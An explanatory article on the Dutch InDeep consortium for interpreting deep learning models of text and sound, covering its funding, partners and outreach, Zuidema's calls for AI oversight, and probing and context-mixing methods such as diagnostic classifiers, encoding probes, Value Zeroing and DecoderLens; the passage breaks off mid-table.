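# Jelle Zuidema and the InDeep consortium on interpreting deep learning for text and sound

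## What is InDeep, and what was it set up to do?

InDeep, short for "Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound", is a Dutch research consortium working on interpretability, the study of how trained AI models turn input into output, in terms people can understand. It focuses on models for text, speech and music. Jelle Zuidema, an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam who publishes as Willem Zuidema, leads the consortium. Its members include researchers from five Dutch universities, as well as companies and public organisations that use such models. The Dutch Research Council (NWO), the national science funder, pays for the work.

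### The black box

In deep learning, programmers set up a network of simple arithmetic units and feed it examples instead of writing the rules by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects the next, until the output is good enough. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of parameters. Anyone with a copy of the model can look up every one of them. But as Zuidema put it in *How do you humanise talking machines (but without the bad parts)?* (2024), an article from Lab42, the University of Amsterdam's AI centre, we don't know what those numbers mean.

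This causes trouble when a model goes wrong. In a 2020 interview with the Dutch newspaper Trouw, Zuidema used Google Translate to translate a Dutch sentence about a doctor who had left "her" handbag at the hospital into Turkish and back. The resulting sentence described the doctor as a man. Engineers can't fix this error by deleting a line of code, because no single line causes it. Zuidema's other example was Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Three years later, Google had not fixed the fault and had only blocked the category. Zuidema compares this to pharmacology, where researchers can develop a working virus inhibitor without knowing in detail why it works, and where a remedy may have side effects.

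Most of the models InDeep studies are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer for text splits a sentence into words or pieces of words and gives each piece a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every position and can use information from other positions to do so. A word's list at a given layer is its representation at that layer. Zuidema used the sentences "The trains are running" and "The trains are not running" as an example with Lab42. At the bottom of the stack, the list for "running" is practically the same in both. Some layers up it can differ, because in the second sentence it includes information from "not". Zuidema's group builds detectors for how the network represents the negation, hoping to step in when a model reasons badly about it.

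A speech model such as wav2vec2 starts from a recording instead. It cuts the sound into frames, each a small fraction of a second long, and computes a representation of every frame at every layer. The spoken word "trains" covers many frames, and nothing in the input marks where one sound stops and the next begins. Wav2vec2 is also self-supervised, meaning its developers trained it on audio without transcripts. Such models still learn a good deal about speech. According to InDeep's *News and Newsletter*, researchers at Berkeley found that the internal states of large speech models represent the movements of the mouth, tongue and vocal tract, although the models had received only sound.

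Since InDeep began, some researchers have questioned how opaque neural networks really are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons (the single units of a network) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Readable neurons would be a big help, but they would still be some way from an explanation that a translator or a doctor could use.

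### The grant

The consortium applied for funding from the Dutch Research Agenda under the title "Opening the Black Box of Deep Learning for Language, Speech and Music". According to Cursor's *Dutch Research Agenda distributes €93 million*, the programme grew out of some 12,000 questions for science that the Dutch public had submitted. It aims to tie research more closely to society, so universities had to bring in outside organisations.

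NWO selected 21 consortia in this round. The University of Groningen's notice *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020), dated 8 December, is usually taken as the start of InDeep. According to the notice, the whole round was worth more than 93 million euros, with 81 million from the Agenda and 12 million from the consortium partners. The decision must have been made by 25 November, when TU Delft (2020) announced its own successful consortia.

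Sources differ on InDeep's share. Groningen's figure is 1.9 million euros, while InterpretingDL's *InDeep*, a page from the research network behind the project, gives 2 million plus in-kind contributions from the partners. Rounding seems the likelier explanation, because InterpretingDL counts those contributions separately from the 2 million. Partner money could also explain the gap, since Utrecht University's *Over 24 million NWA-funding for five projects from Utrecht* says its own figures for the same round exclude partner contributions.

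The disagreement about the end date matters more, because it determines whether InDeep is still running. InterpretingDL gives its dates as mid 2021 to mid 2026, while VU Amsterdam (the Vrije Universiteit) lists it as active, from 1 September 2021 to 31 August 2027. The VU's dates are probably more reliable, because they are exact dates from a project register rather than a rough plan. The start date also fits with InDeep celebrating its fourth birthday in September 2025. InDeep is therefore most likely still running, in its final year, though it has gone rather quiet. In August 2026, the newest entries on its *Events* page were from December 2025, and the contracts of its first two doctoral students had already ended.

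### People and partners

Zuidema earned a doctorate in linguistics at Edinburgh in 2005 and has worked since 2004 at Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), according to *Willem Zuidema*, a profile by BrIAS, the Brussels institute where he was a senior fellow in 2025. He came to neural networks through an interest in how the brain handles language. ILLC's *Members* lists 2008 as the year of his first publication on neural parsing, the use of neural networks to analyse sentence structure. In 2015 he co-published a tree-shaped network now known as the TreeLSTM, at the same time as groups from Stanford and Montreal. In 2016 he and his students introduced diagnostic classification, a test of what information a network's representations contain.

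The other leaders cover a wide spread of subjects, and several of them are not primarily AI researchers:

- At the University of Amsterdam, Tom Lentz works on prosody (the melody and stress of speech) and John Ashley Burgoyne on computational musicology.
- At VU Amsterdam, Antske Fokkens works on research method in computational linguistics, including whether results can be reproduced.
- At Tilburg University, Afra Alishahi models how people acquire language, and Grzegorz Chrupała studies models that learn language from speech and images.
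- At the University of Groningen, Arianna Bisazza works on machine translation and on language models for a diverse range of languages.
- At Radboud University in Nijmegen, Louis ten Bosch works on speech recognition and human speech comprehension, and Iris Hendrickx on text mining and human-annotated text.

Alishahi and Chrupała had also helped organise the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, which ILLC describes as the first official venue for analysing neural networks for language.

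The outside partners in 2020 included the telecom company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte, the music service Chordify, four firms that work with text (Textkernel, FloodTags, GlobalTextware and AIgent) and Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's openly available models. The public and non-profit partners were the applied research organisation TNO, the technology and society institute Waag, the museum muZIEum and the Stichting Open Spraaktechnologie, a foundation for open speech technology. ILLC published the same list when it announced the award. The later lists, from InterpretingDL and from Radboud University's *InDeep*, omit Hugging Face and the speech foundation but include the other ten partners.

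### Three kinds of task

The plan's central question, stated most directly on Radboud's page, is which classes of application require which analysis techniques. InDeep sorted applications into three groups, which it calls justification, augmentation and interaction tasks, and did not assume that one method of explanation would suit everybody.

A justification task gives the user meaningful feedback on a result. VU Amsterdam's example is fraud detection in large collections of email. If a model flags one message out of a hundred thousand, the investigator needs an accurate account of what in the message made the model flag it. An explanation that only sounds sensible could mislead the investigation. Zuidema gave a medical example in Lab42's *Jelle Zuidema*. A system may correctly report cancer in a scan without showing where it is, but a surgeon needs to know the tumour's location to remove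 it.

The aim of augmentation is to improve the model. Researchers use interpretability techniques to bring in knowledge from outside deep learning, such as adding what linguists and translators know about language to a machine translation system. They judge success by whether the translations improve, and the end user may never see an explanation.

Interaction is the most scientifically demanding of the three. Users get information about how the system operates, and their own input then feeds into the model's internal states. InDeep's example is adapting speech recognition to non-standard accents and dialects. This requires researchers to find numbers inside the model that correlate with a regional accent and to show that changing them improves the transcript.

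### Promised and documented activities

Besides fundamental and applied research, the plan included master classes for industry, software and online demos, and a public programme of citizen science, lectures, concerts, debates and nights in the museum. On 2 November 2023 InDeep held a masterclass on explaining foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Participants tried out explanation techniques for language models, and a public meetup on alternatives to ChatGPT followed. A second masterclass took place in December 2025 at Deloitte in Amsterdam. One of its themes was the trade-off between faithful explanations, which accurately describe what the model computed, and explanations that people can follow. Zuidema spoke there about what to do when the input or output is too much to explain in full.

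The main event for researchers was a three-hour tutorial on 17 August 2025 at Interspeech, a large speech technology conference, in Rotterdam. The conference programme, Interspeech's *Slot 3 Tutorials (15:30-18:30)*, confirms the consortium's involvement. The tutorial began with ways to measure what speech models encode, such as the identity of speech sounds and the placing of stress, and moved on to interventions that test whether a model uses that information. The slides and programming notebooks are public, at InterpretingDL's *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025). At the same conference, Hendrickx and a master's student, Daan Brugmans, showed visitors a game in which the system guessed a speaker's emotions from the sound of their Dutch or English, and more than 50 people played it.

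ILLC's *Tools and Tutorials* also lists a six-part video series and Inseq, a software library for explaining text-generating models that has been downloaded more than 25,000 times. Gabriele Sarti, who created Inseq, became the first InDeep student to complete a doctorate, with a dissertation on interpretability for machine translation, in Groningen on 11 December 2025. Hosein Mohebbi's defence was to follow.

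The public programme is less complete. Members gave talks and interviews when ChatGPT was released, and Zuidema appeared on the TV programme Nieuwsuur. A doctoral student, Marcel Vélez Vásquez, co-organised the 2025 AI Song Contest in Amsterdam, which comes close to the promised concerts. Neither the news page nor the events page lists a citizen science project or a museum night.

### Zuidema's case for oversight

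OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a little over a year into the project. Zuidema then co-wrote two comments in *Nature* that made the argument for transparency to a much larger audience. In the first, *ChatGPT: five priorities for research* (9 February 2023), van Dis, Bollen, Zuidema and colleagues asked how scientists should respond to such systems. According to The Publication Plan's summary, *ChatGPT – key priorities for research and publishing* (2023), they recommended that human experts keep checking what the systems produce, and that authors and journals declare when they have used them. They also recommended embracing the benefits while watching for a loss of skills, and holding a wide international debate.

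The remaining priority is investment in non-profit, open-source AI under democratic control and with public training data. It is the closest to InDeep's own work, because most of the consortium's methods need access to the numbers inside a model, which a company that sells only the output can withhold.

The debate began in April 2023 at a summit in Amsterdam. The University of Amsterdam's *Summit on responsible AI for science* (2023) lists representatives of UNESCO's science-ethics committee, the OECD and the World Economic Forum among the participants. These discussions led to the second comment, *Living guidelines for generative AI*, published on 26 October. In it, Bockting, van Dis, van Rooij and colleagues (2023) went beyond recommending good practice and called for an independent scientific body to test and certify generative AI systems.

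It is hard to say how much this achieved. InDeep reports that the first comment was the fifteenth most cited AI paper of 2023 in a count by the company Zeta Alpha. ILLC's *Our research*, written by Zuidema's lab, states that the European Union adopted the guidelines in adapted form. The European Commission does have a document with a very similar name, *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025), which reached its third version in May 2026. The name makes some influence plausible, but it does not establish how much of the content came from Amsterdam. Guidelines are in any case a weaker instrument than a body that certifies systems.

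Zuidema's view on requiring AI to be explainable seems to have shifted somewhat. In 2020 he told Trouw that AI would not become good enough if society kept insisting on "explainable by design", the demand that makers be able to explain and guarantee what a system does. He thought it better to accept the black box and study it, making it "explainable by hard work". In the 2024 Lab42 article he hoped for legislation that would impose safety requirements on the use of language models. *Weesper AI-onderzoeker Jelle Zuidema te gast bij Science Café Weesp*, published by WeesperNieuws on 2 October 2026 ahead of a public lecture in his home town, reported his view that users must be able to understand how a model reaches an outcome. He added that developers can take this into account while programming, and that a system nobody can explain well enough may be unsuitable for a given use.

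These statements are partly compatible. Hard work on a black box sometimes fails, and the 2026 statement covers what should happen then. But Zuidema is also interested in design again. BrIAS lists "concept bottlenecks" among his latest interests. These are networks built so that a decision has to pass through a set of concepts that people can name.

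## What information do text and speech models store, and how can it be measured?

### Diagnostic classification

A representation consists of several hundred numbers, and researchers can learn very little by looking at them directly. So in 2016 Zuidema and two of his students trained a second, much simpler model, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to use those numbers to predict something about the input. Most researchers now use the term "probe" or "decoding probe" for any simple model that predicts a property, such as word class, from a representation.

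Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, tried the idea on arithmetic first. Sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)) have brackets within brackets, much as sentences have clauses within clauses, but the meaning of a sum is one exact number. They trained small recurrent networks to solve such sums. A recurrent network is an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state, again a list of numbers, forward to the next.

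A network could solve such a sum from left to right in at least two ways. It could work out each bracket separately, storing the earlier results until the bracket closes, or it could keep a running total and remember whether to add or subtract the next number. At the 3 in the example, a network using the first method would hold 5 (2 + 3), and one using the second would hold 0 (5 − 2 − 3).

To find out which it was, the researchers stopped training the network and recorded its state after every symbol. For each of the two methods, they fitted a linear model to predict, from the network's state, the intermediate result that method would give at that point. A linear model only multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. They chose such a simple model because a more powerful one might do the arithmetic itself instead of reading out what the network had stored. On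 5,000 sums of nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket results. The network apparently kept something like a running total, though the fit was poor for sums whose brackets nest to the right.

In the longer journal version, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) argued that a diagnostic classifier's high accuracy indicates that the network computes the information the classifier predicts. They also warned that a complex classifier might infer features the network never uses.

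The best early support for the method came from a study of real sentences, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a classifier to decode from a recurrent language model's state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, which the model needs to choose the right verb form several words later. When the model later chose the wrong form, its state had often already encoded the number incorrectly at the subject. So the researchers paused the model just after the subject, used the classifier to shift the state slightly towards the correct answer, and let the model continue. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This suggests that the classifier had found information the model uses, since changing an irrelevant pattern would hardly have helped with the verb. The intervention is not a practical way to improve a model, because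 someone has to supply the correct answer.

### Stored but not used

A high probe score shows that a simple model can extract the property from the representation, but not whether the original model does so. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to researchers training the probe after the model and separately from it, without involving the model's own task.

The score may not even reveal much about the representation, because a probe with enough capacity can memorise which label goes with which word. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang correct for this by giving each word a random label and training the same probe again. Any success on the random labels must come from memorising, so they subtract that score from the real one. Linear probes tend to do better on this test than complex ones.

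In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and it did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Memorising doesn't explain these results, because the researchers kept the words for each answer separate between training and testing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. With random starting values, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

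Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether the text transformer BERT uses the information it stores. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed whatever the probe relied on from the representation, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Before the removal, a probe was 85.1% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. But removing information about broad word classes, such as noun and verb, cut that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, far more than removing an equal number of random directions did.

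Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, since they intervened near the end of the model. The result is still broadly consistent with the verb experiment. Models use only some of the properties they store, and the decoding score poorly predicts which ones.

### Grammar in speech models

InDeep researchers found a different weakness of decoding probes when they looked for grammar in speech models. Learning grammar can help a self-supervised speech model during training, when it has to identify what belongs in a missing part of a recording. For example, if "are" is missing from "The chapters of the book are short", the model can identify it more easily if it has stored that the subject is plural.

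In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) tested wav2vec2, the similar model HuBERT, versions of wav2vec2 fine-tuned (trained further) for transcription, and two models that had also learned to match speech with pictures. They used the text model BERT for comparison. Their data were about 24,600 audiobook utterances and 27,500 spoken picture captions, all in English. They used a parser to produce a grammatical tree for each utterance, which divides it into nested phrases. One probe predicted the number of levels in the tree. The other used the similarity between two utterances' representations to predict the similarity between their trees with the words removed.

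Both probes found a moderate amount of grammar in the speech models, mostly in the middle layers, and more in the large model than in the small ones. BERT stored more than the speech models did. Shen and colleagues compared these results with a control called a bag of words, which lists the words in an utterance without their order. The list contains no sentence structure, but it can still predict a good deal about the tree, because long sentences tend to have deep trees and a word like "which" usually introduces a clause. From this comparison, they concluded that most of the grammar in the speech models was entangled with the identity of the words, and that their probes could not separate the two.

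### What training on Dutch adds

Most of this research used English, so it was unclear whether speech models learn a particular language or mainly the general acoustics of speech. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) compared four wav2vec2 models of the same design. They trained one themselves on 831 hours of Dutch, including conversations, interviews, news and audiobooks. The English model was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the multilingual model on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages. About 4,500 of those hours were in Dutch, more than five times as many as the Dutch model had. The fourth model was trained on 600 hours of non-speech sounds.

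They measured the representations in several ways:

- A decoding probe had to identify which of 37 Dutch speech sounds a representation belonged to.
- The ABX test needs no training. It takes two samples of one sound (A and X) and one of another (B), and checks whether X's representation is closer to A's than to B's.
- Clustering scores measure how tightly samples of the same sound or word group together, and how far apart the groups lie.
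- For words, the researchers also checked whether pairs that were close together in the speech model were close in fastText, a text model that puts words with similar uses near each other.

The Dutch model had a moderate to substantial advantage on most of these. The advantage was smaller for speech sounds, many of which Dutch shares with English and other European languages, but it was clear for more typically Dutch vowels, such as those in *neus* (nose) and *huis* (house). The trained probe showed a clear advantage for speech sounds, while the ABX test showed much less of one. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that the specifically Dutch information occupies a small part of the representation, which a trained probe can pick out, whereas ABX compares the representations as a whole.

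The size of the gain is clearest in transcription. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on 78 hours of read-aloud Dutch and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Test recordings | Dutch | Multilingual | English | Non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-aloud speech, as in fine-tuning | 10.4 | 12.7 | 21.5 | 43.5 |
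| Audiobooks | 15.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 58.6 |
| Short read-aloud segments | 21.0 | 34.2 | 47.9 | 78.4 |
| News and telephone calls | 25.2 | 37.2 | 53.1 | 75.7 |
| Face-to-face conversation | 65.6 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 94.9 |

The Dutch model made 17% to 39% fewer errors than the multilingual one. It made about half as many errors as the English model, except in conversation, where all four models did badly.

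The Dutch model's advantage is probably not due to language alone. The first three test sets come from the same collections as its training recordings, and it was the only model trained on everyday conversation. But it also made about a third fewer errors than the multilingual model on the news and telephone recordings, which come from elsewhere. A modest amount of speech in the right language can therefore probably beat a much larger mixture of languages, at least for models of this size. The study does not establish whether the better representations caused the better transcripts.

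### The encoding probe

A piece of information can be easy to decode even if it takes up only a small part of a representation, so we can learn little about the rest from decoding scores. *Beyond Decodability*, which Shen, Bentum and colleagues published in May 2026 with InDeep funding, begins with this problem. From a single frame of sound in wav2vec2, a decoding probe can identify the speaker with up to 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with up to 70.3%, averaged over all speakers or sounds so that common ones don't dominate. This difference alone doesn't show that the model stores more about the speaker.

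The two scores can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in difficulty. Always naming the most common speaker would be right about 0.4% of the time, while guessing the speech sound would be right far more often, since there are only a few dozen. The scores also don't measure how much of the representation a property takes up. A small, consistent difference in a few of the numbers is enough for a perfect score.

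The encoding probe reverses the direction. It starts from known properties of the input and tries to reconstruct the representation, as neuroscientists already do with brain activity. Shen's team used five sets of features:

- **Acoustics:** 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness.
- **Phonetics:** the probability of each speech sound at that moment.
- **Speaker:** a label for the person talking.
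- **Syntax:** the word's class, grammatical role, position and depth in the tree, plus the depth of the whole tree and the number of words.
- **Lexicon:** 100 numbers from fastText that stand for the word.

Write y for all the features of one frame and x for its representation, which in these models has 768 numbers. The probe is a linear regression:

x̂ = Wy + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and W and b are weights chosen to keep the squared error small. The version used, ridge regression, also penalises large weights. The researchers fitted it on 80% of the data and measured the unexplained variance (UV) on the rest:

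UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared differences between the real representations and the reconstructions. SS_tot is the same sum with the average representation in place of the reconstructions. A UV of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a UV of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the average.

Next they removed one feature set, fitted the regression again and looked at how much UV rose:

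Contribution of speaker = UV(all features except speaker) − UV(all features)

These differences are all on the same scale because every regression reconstructs the same numbers. Comparing regressions this way also accounts for the overlap between grammar and words. If a word's class adds nothing once the word itself is known, removing the class does not change UV.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the results of the two kinds of probe can differ. Suppose a representation consists of only two numbers, and there are two speakers and two sounds.

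| Frame (invented) | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, "a" | 10 | 1 |
| Anna, "s" | −10 | 1 |
| Ben, "a" | 10 | −1 |
| Ben, "s" | −10 | −1 |

A decoding probe scores 100% on both properties, because the sign of the first number gives the sound and the sign of the second gives the speaker. Both averages are 0, so SS_tot is 4 × (10² + 1²) = 404. With both features, the reconstruction is perfect and UV is 0. Without the speaker, the best prediction for the second number is 0, which leaves an error of 4 × 1² = 4 and a UV of 4/404, or about 0.01. The speaker therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation, even though the probe decodes it perfectly. Without the sound, UV is 400/404, or about 0.99.

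The main experiments covered BERT and three versions of wav2vec2: the original, one fine-tuned for transcription and one fine-tuned to recognise speakers. The data came from 100 hours of English audiobooks, which provided about 230,000 samples for the speech models and 180,000 for BERT. Shen and colleagues plot the changes in UV layer by layer and interpret them mainly by comparing their sizes.

In the original wav2vec2, removing speaker information raised UV less than removing phonetic or acoustic information did. Speaker information, which scored 94.5%, therefore contributed less than the property that scored 70.3%. Fine-tuning for transcription further reduced the contribution of speaker information and increased that of phonetic information in the upper layers, as expected, since the transcript should be the same whoever is talking.

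By contrast, in the last four layers of the version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, UV was close to 0 with all features and close to 1 without the speaker. Removing phonetics or acoustics made hardly any difference in those layers, although a decoding probe could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline. This result may not apply to speaker recognition in general, because the team fine-tuned that model on the same set of audiobooks it used for the probe. A public speaker-recognition model, fine-tuned on other recordings, gave results much like those of the original wav2vec2.

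For grammar, results from the new method partly revise the conclusion of *Wave to Syntax*. In BERT and both speech models tested (the original and the one fine-tuned for transcription), removing the lexicon raised UV more than removing syntax. But removing syntax while keeping the lexicon also raised UV, so word identity can't account for everything. The lexicon and syntax both contributed more in BERT than in the speech models, and fine-tuning for transcription increased both contributions.

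It is less certain how much of the syntax contribution reflects grammar. The syntax features include a word's position and the length of the sentence, which a transformer might store for reasons unrelated to grammar. The 100 fastText numbers also represent a word imperfectly, so the syntax features may be supplying some of the information about the word that those numbers miss.

Lexicon's lead over syntax also needs careful interpretation, because a feature set with more numbers has more chances to explain something. When the researchers compressed the lexicon set for wav2vec2 from 100 numbers to 25, it kept about 57% of its contribution, and with 10 numbers it kept about 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across models more than rankings of different features within a model. The finding that acoustics outweighs the speaker in the original wav2vec2 is less open to this objection,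 because the speaker set has a separate column for every speaker, far more than the 25 acoustic measurements, and still contributed less.

A feature can also account for a large share of the variation but have little effect on the output. In the invented example, the next layer could multiply the first number by zero and the second by a hundred. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding probe is observational. It measures statistical associations between features and representations, so it cannot establish what causes what or which features the model uses in its computations.

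## How do these models combine and process their input across layers?

A probe shows what information a representation contains at one layer, but not how it got there. In "The trains are not running", the representation of "running" can include the negation only if information has moved there from "not". Researchers call this movement between positions context mixing. InDeep's main studies of it date from 2023 and 2024. They used models that are small by today's standards, but other groups have since tried several of the methods on larger ones.

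### The trouble with attention weights

A transformer moves information between positions by a mechanism called attention. At each layer it computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares i's query with every key and turns the results into attention weights, which add up to 1. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results:

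zᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, vⱼ is j's value vector, and zᵢ is the mixture. A layer computes several such mixtures in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Many early studies used attention weights to measure context mixing because they are easy to extract and plot. But a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing, and Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that models can assign large weights to small vectors, particularly for frequent and uninformative words. Mixing is also only one step in the layer. The model adds the mixture to the position's old representation through a residual connection, then passes the sum through a feed-forward network, which handles each position separately and can change the result considerably.

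In 2020, Zuidema and Samira Abnar had already proposed a correction called attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the top. Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Kobayashi's team checked this in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) and found that the share coming from other positions was considerably below half.

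### Value Zeroing

Hosein Mohebbi, Zuidema, Chrupała and Alishahi proposed a different measure in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). Value Zeroing measures how much position j contributes to position i at one layer:

1. Run the model normally and record i's representation at the end of the layer.
2. Set j's value vector to zero in every attention head. Leave the queries and keys alone, so that the attention weights stay the same.
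3. Compute the rest of the layer again, including the residual connection and the feed-forward network.
4. Take the cosine distance between the new representation of i and the old one.

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(new, old)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The second step distinguishes the method from deleting a word, which would also change the attention weights. The score would then mix the effect of losing that word with the effect of redistributing attention among the others.

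This example uses the sentence "the trains run", with invented vectors of two numbers each, and leaves out the feed-forward network. The old representation of "run" is (3.5, 0).

| Word (invented) | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | "run" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) | (3.7, 3) | 0.0007 |
| trains | 0.3 | (0, 10) | (0, 3) | (4, 0) | 0.2 |
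| run | 0.1 | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (3.8, 3) | 0.0003 |

Adding the three contributions to (3.5, 0) gives (4, 3). Without "trains", the sum is (4, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, so the score for "trains" is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. "The" has twice the attention weight of "trains", but removing it hardly changes the result.

The team tested Value Zeroing mainly on BERT, with English sentences in which one word, the cue, decides the form of another. They hid "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", and BERT had to choose between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends on the cue, "pictures". BERT was right 96% of the time even before fine-tuning, so it was presumably using the cue. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other context-mixing measures did, across all layers. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

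The scores also correlated with the results of a probe for singular and plural across BERT's layers, at 0.65, against 0.52 for the best rival and 0.10 for raw attention. In the hardest test, which checked whether the scores were faithful to what the model computed, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and measured how much BERT's probability for the right form fell. Value Zeroing, combined across layers by rollout, correlated with these falls at 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. This was the best result of any method tested, but the correlation was still weak, perhaps partly because of rollout's assumption about residual connections.

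Value Zeroing is a causal intervention, a change to a model's input or internal state that tests whether the changed part affects the output. Here the output is only the representation at the end of one layer, so the score shows that j affected i in that layer, but not what information moved or whether later layers used it. Because the method removes one position at a time, it can also miss a word whose information is available elsewhere in the sentence.

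A 2026 test by researchers outside InDeep produced good results for Value Zeroing, though raw attention also did well. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used InDeep's Inseq software to compare eight ways of scoring how much each source word contributes to each translated word. They fed the scores from an existing translation model into the attention of a new one and measured how much its translations improved. With scores from the multilingual model mBART, Value Zeroing came first for all three language pairs. It raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by as much as 35.9 points for French to English, compared with as much as 32.6 for raw attention. With scores from a smaller model, Marian-MT, raw attention was among the best three methods.

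Attention weights averaged over all layers and heads can be quite good at matching source words to translated words. But Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the scores from the finished translation and gave them to a second model during testing as well as training, so the scores revealed part of the answer. They could therefore help the second model without accurately describing what the first one did.

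### Singular and plural in spoken French

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to sound in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. They needed recordings in which they knew which word the model had to use, so they chose French sentences containing homophones. *Livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound the same, so a model transcribing *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books") has to use *les* to determine that *livres* ends in *s*.

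The study compared two designs. Two models of the wav2vec2 family, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, have only an encoder, a stack of layers that processes the recording and produces letters directly from its top layer. Three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper also have a decoder, a second stack that generates the transcript piece by piece, using the encoder's final representations and the text generated so far. The researchers picked 1,000 recordings in which all five models had transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word correctly. A spoken word covered 19 frames on average, so they zeroed the value vectors of all the cue's frames together.

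In XLSR-53, the cue contributed most to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. A decoding probe for singular and plural also improved sharply at layer 10. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the cue contributed little more than in an untrained copy of the model, apart from a slight rise in some layers near the top. The contribution appeared in the decoder instead, mostly from the written *les* in the transcript so far.

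To check this against the models' output, the researchers silenced the cue in the recording. The encoder-only models became much less confident in the correct spelling, while Whisper's confidence hardly changed. It fell sharply when they left the recording intact and blanked out the cue in the text Whisper had already written. This is better causal evidence than the Value Zeroing scores alone because it measures the effect on the transcription.

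Whisper's encoder does, however, carry expectations about which words go together. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the speech company aiOla, tested the larger Whisper-large-v3 on 700 artificial recordings with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced parts of its internal state with what the same parts computed for white noise. This restored the spoken word in 130 cases when done in the encoder and in 126 when done in the decoder. The finding is compatible with the French study, which covered only grammatical number, with a single cue.

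*Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for text in a much newer kind of system, a speech translation model with 7 billion parameters that first transcribes a recording and then translates it using both the sound and the transcript. The model could in theory use the sound to correct errors in the transcript, but according to Value Zeroing, the sound accounted for only about 2% of the contributions during translation. When the researchers put wrong words into the transcript, translation quality fell almost as fast as it did without access to the sound. Training on some deliberately faulty transcripts raised the sound's share to about 5% and made the model much more robust. Because the Value Zeroing results agree with the model's behaviour, this is the most convincing outside use of the method so far.

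### Decoding the middle of the encoder

Value Zeroing gives a table of scores. DecoderLens, which Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, developed for models with an encoder and a decoder, gives ordinary text. Normally the decoder receives the output of the encoder's last layer. DecoderLens stops at an earlier layer i and sends that layer's representations instead:

DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(f(Enc(w)ᵢ))

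Here w is the input, Enc(w)ᵢ is the encoder's representation of it at layer i, f is the scaling step that normally follows the last layer, and Dec is the unchanged decoder. The method needs no extra training. For a recording of "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy", the 24 encoder layers of Whisper-medium gave results like these:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | nothing |
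| 9 | "tornado" |
| 14 | "tony i am glad you are here" |
| 15–19 | "turning off gadgets that are not news can save a lot of energy" |
| 20 | the same, with "used" for "news" |
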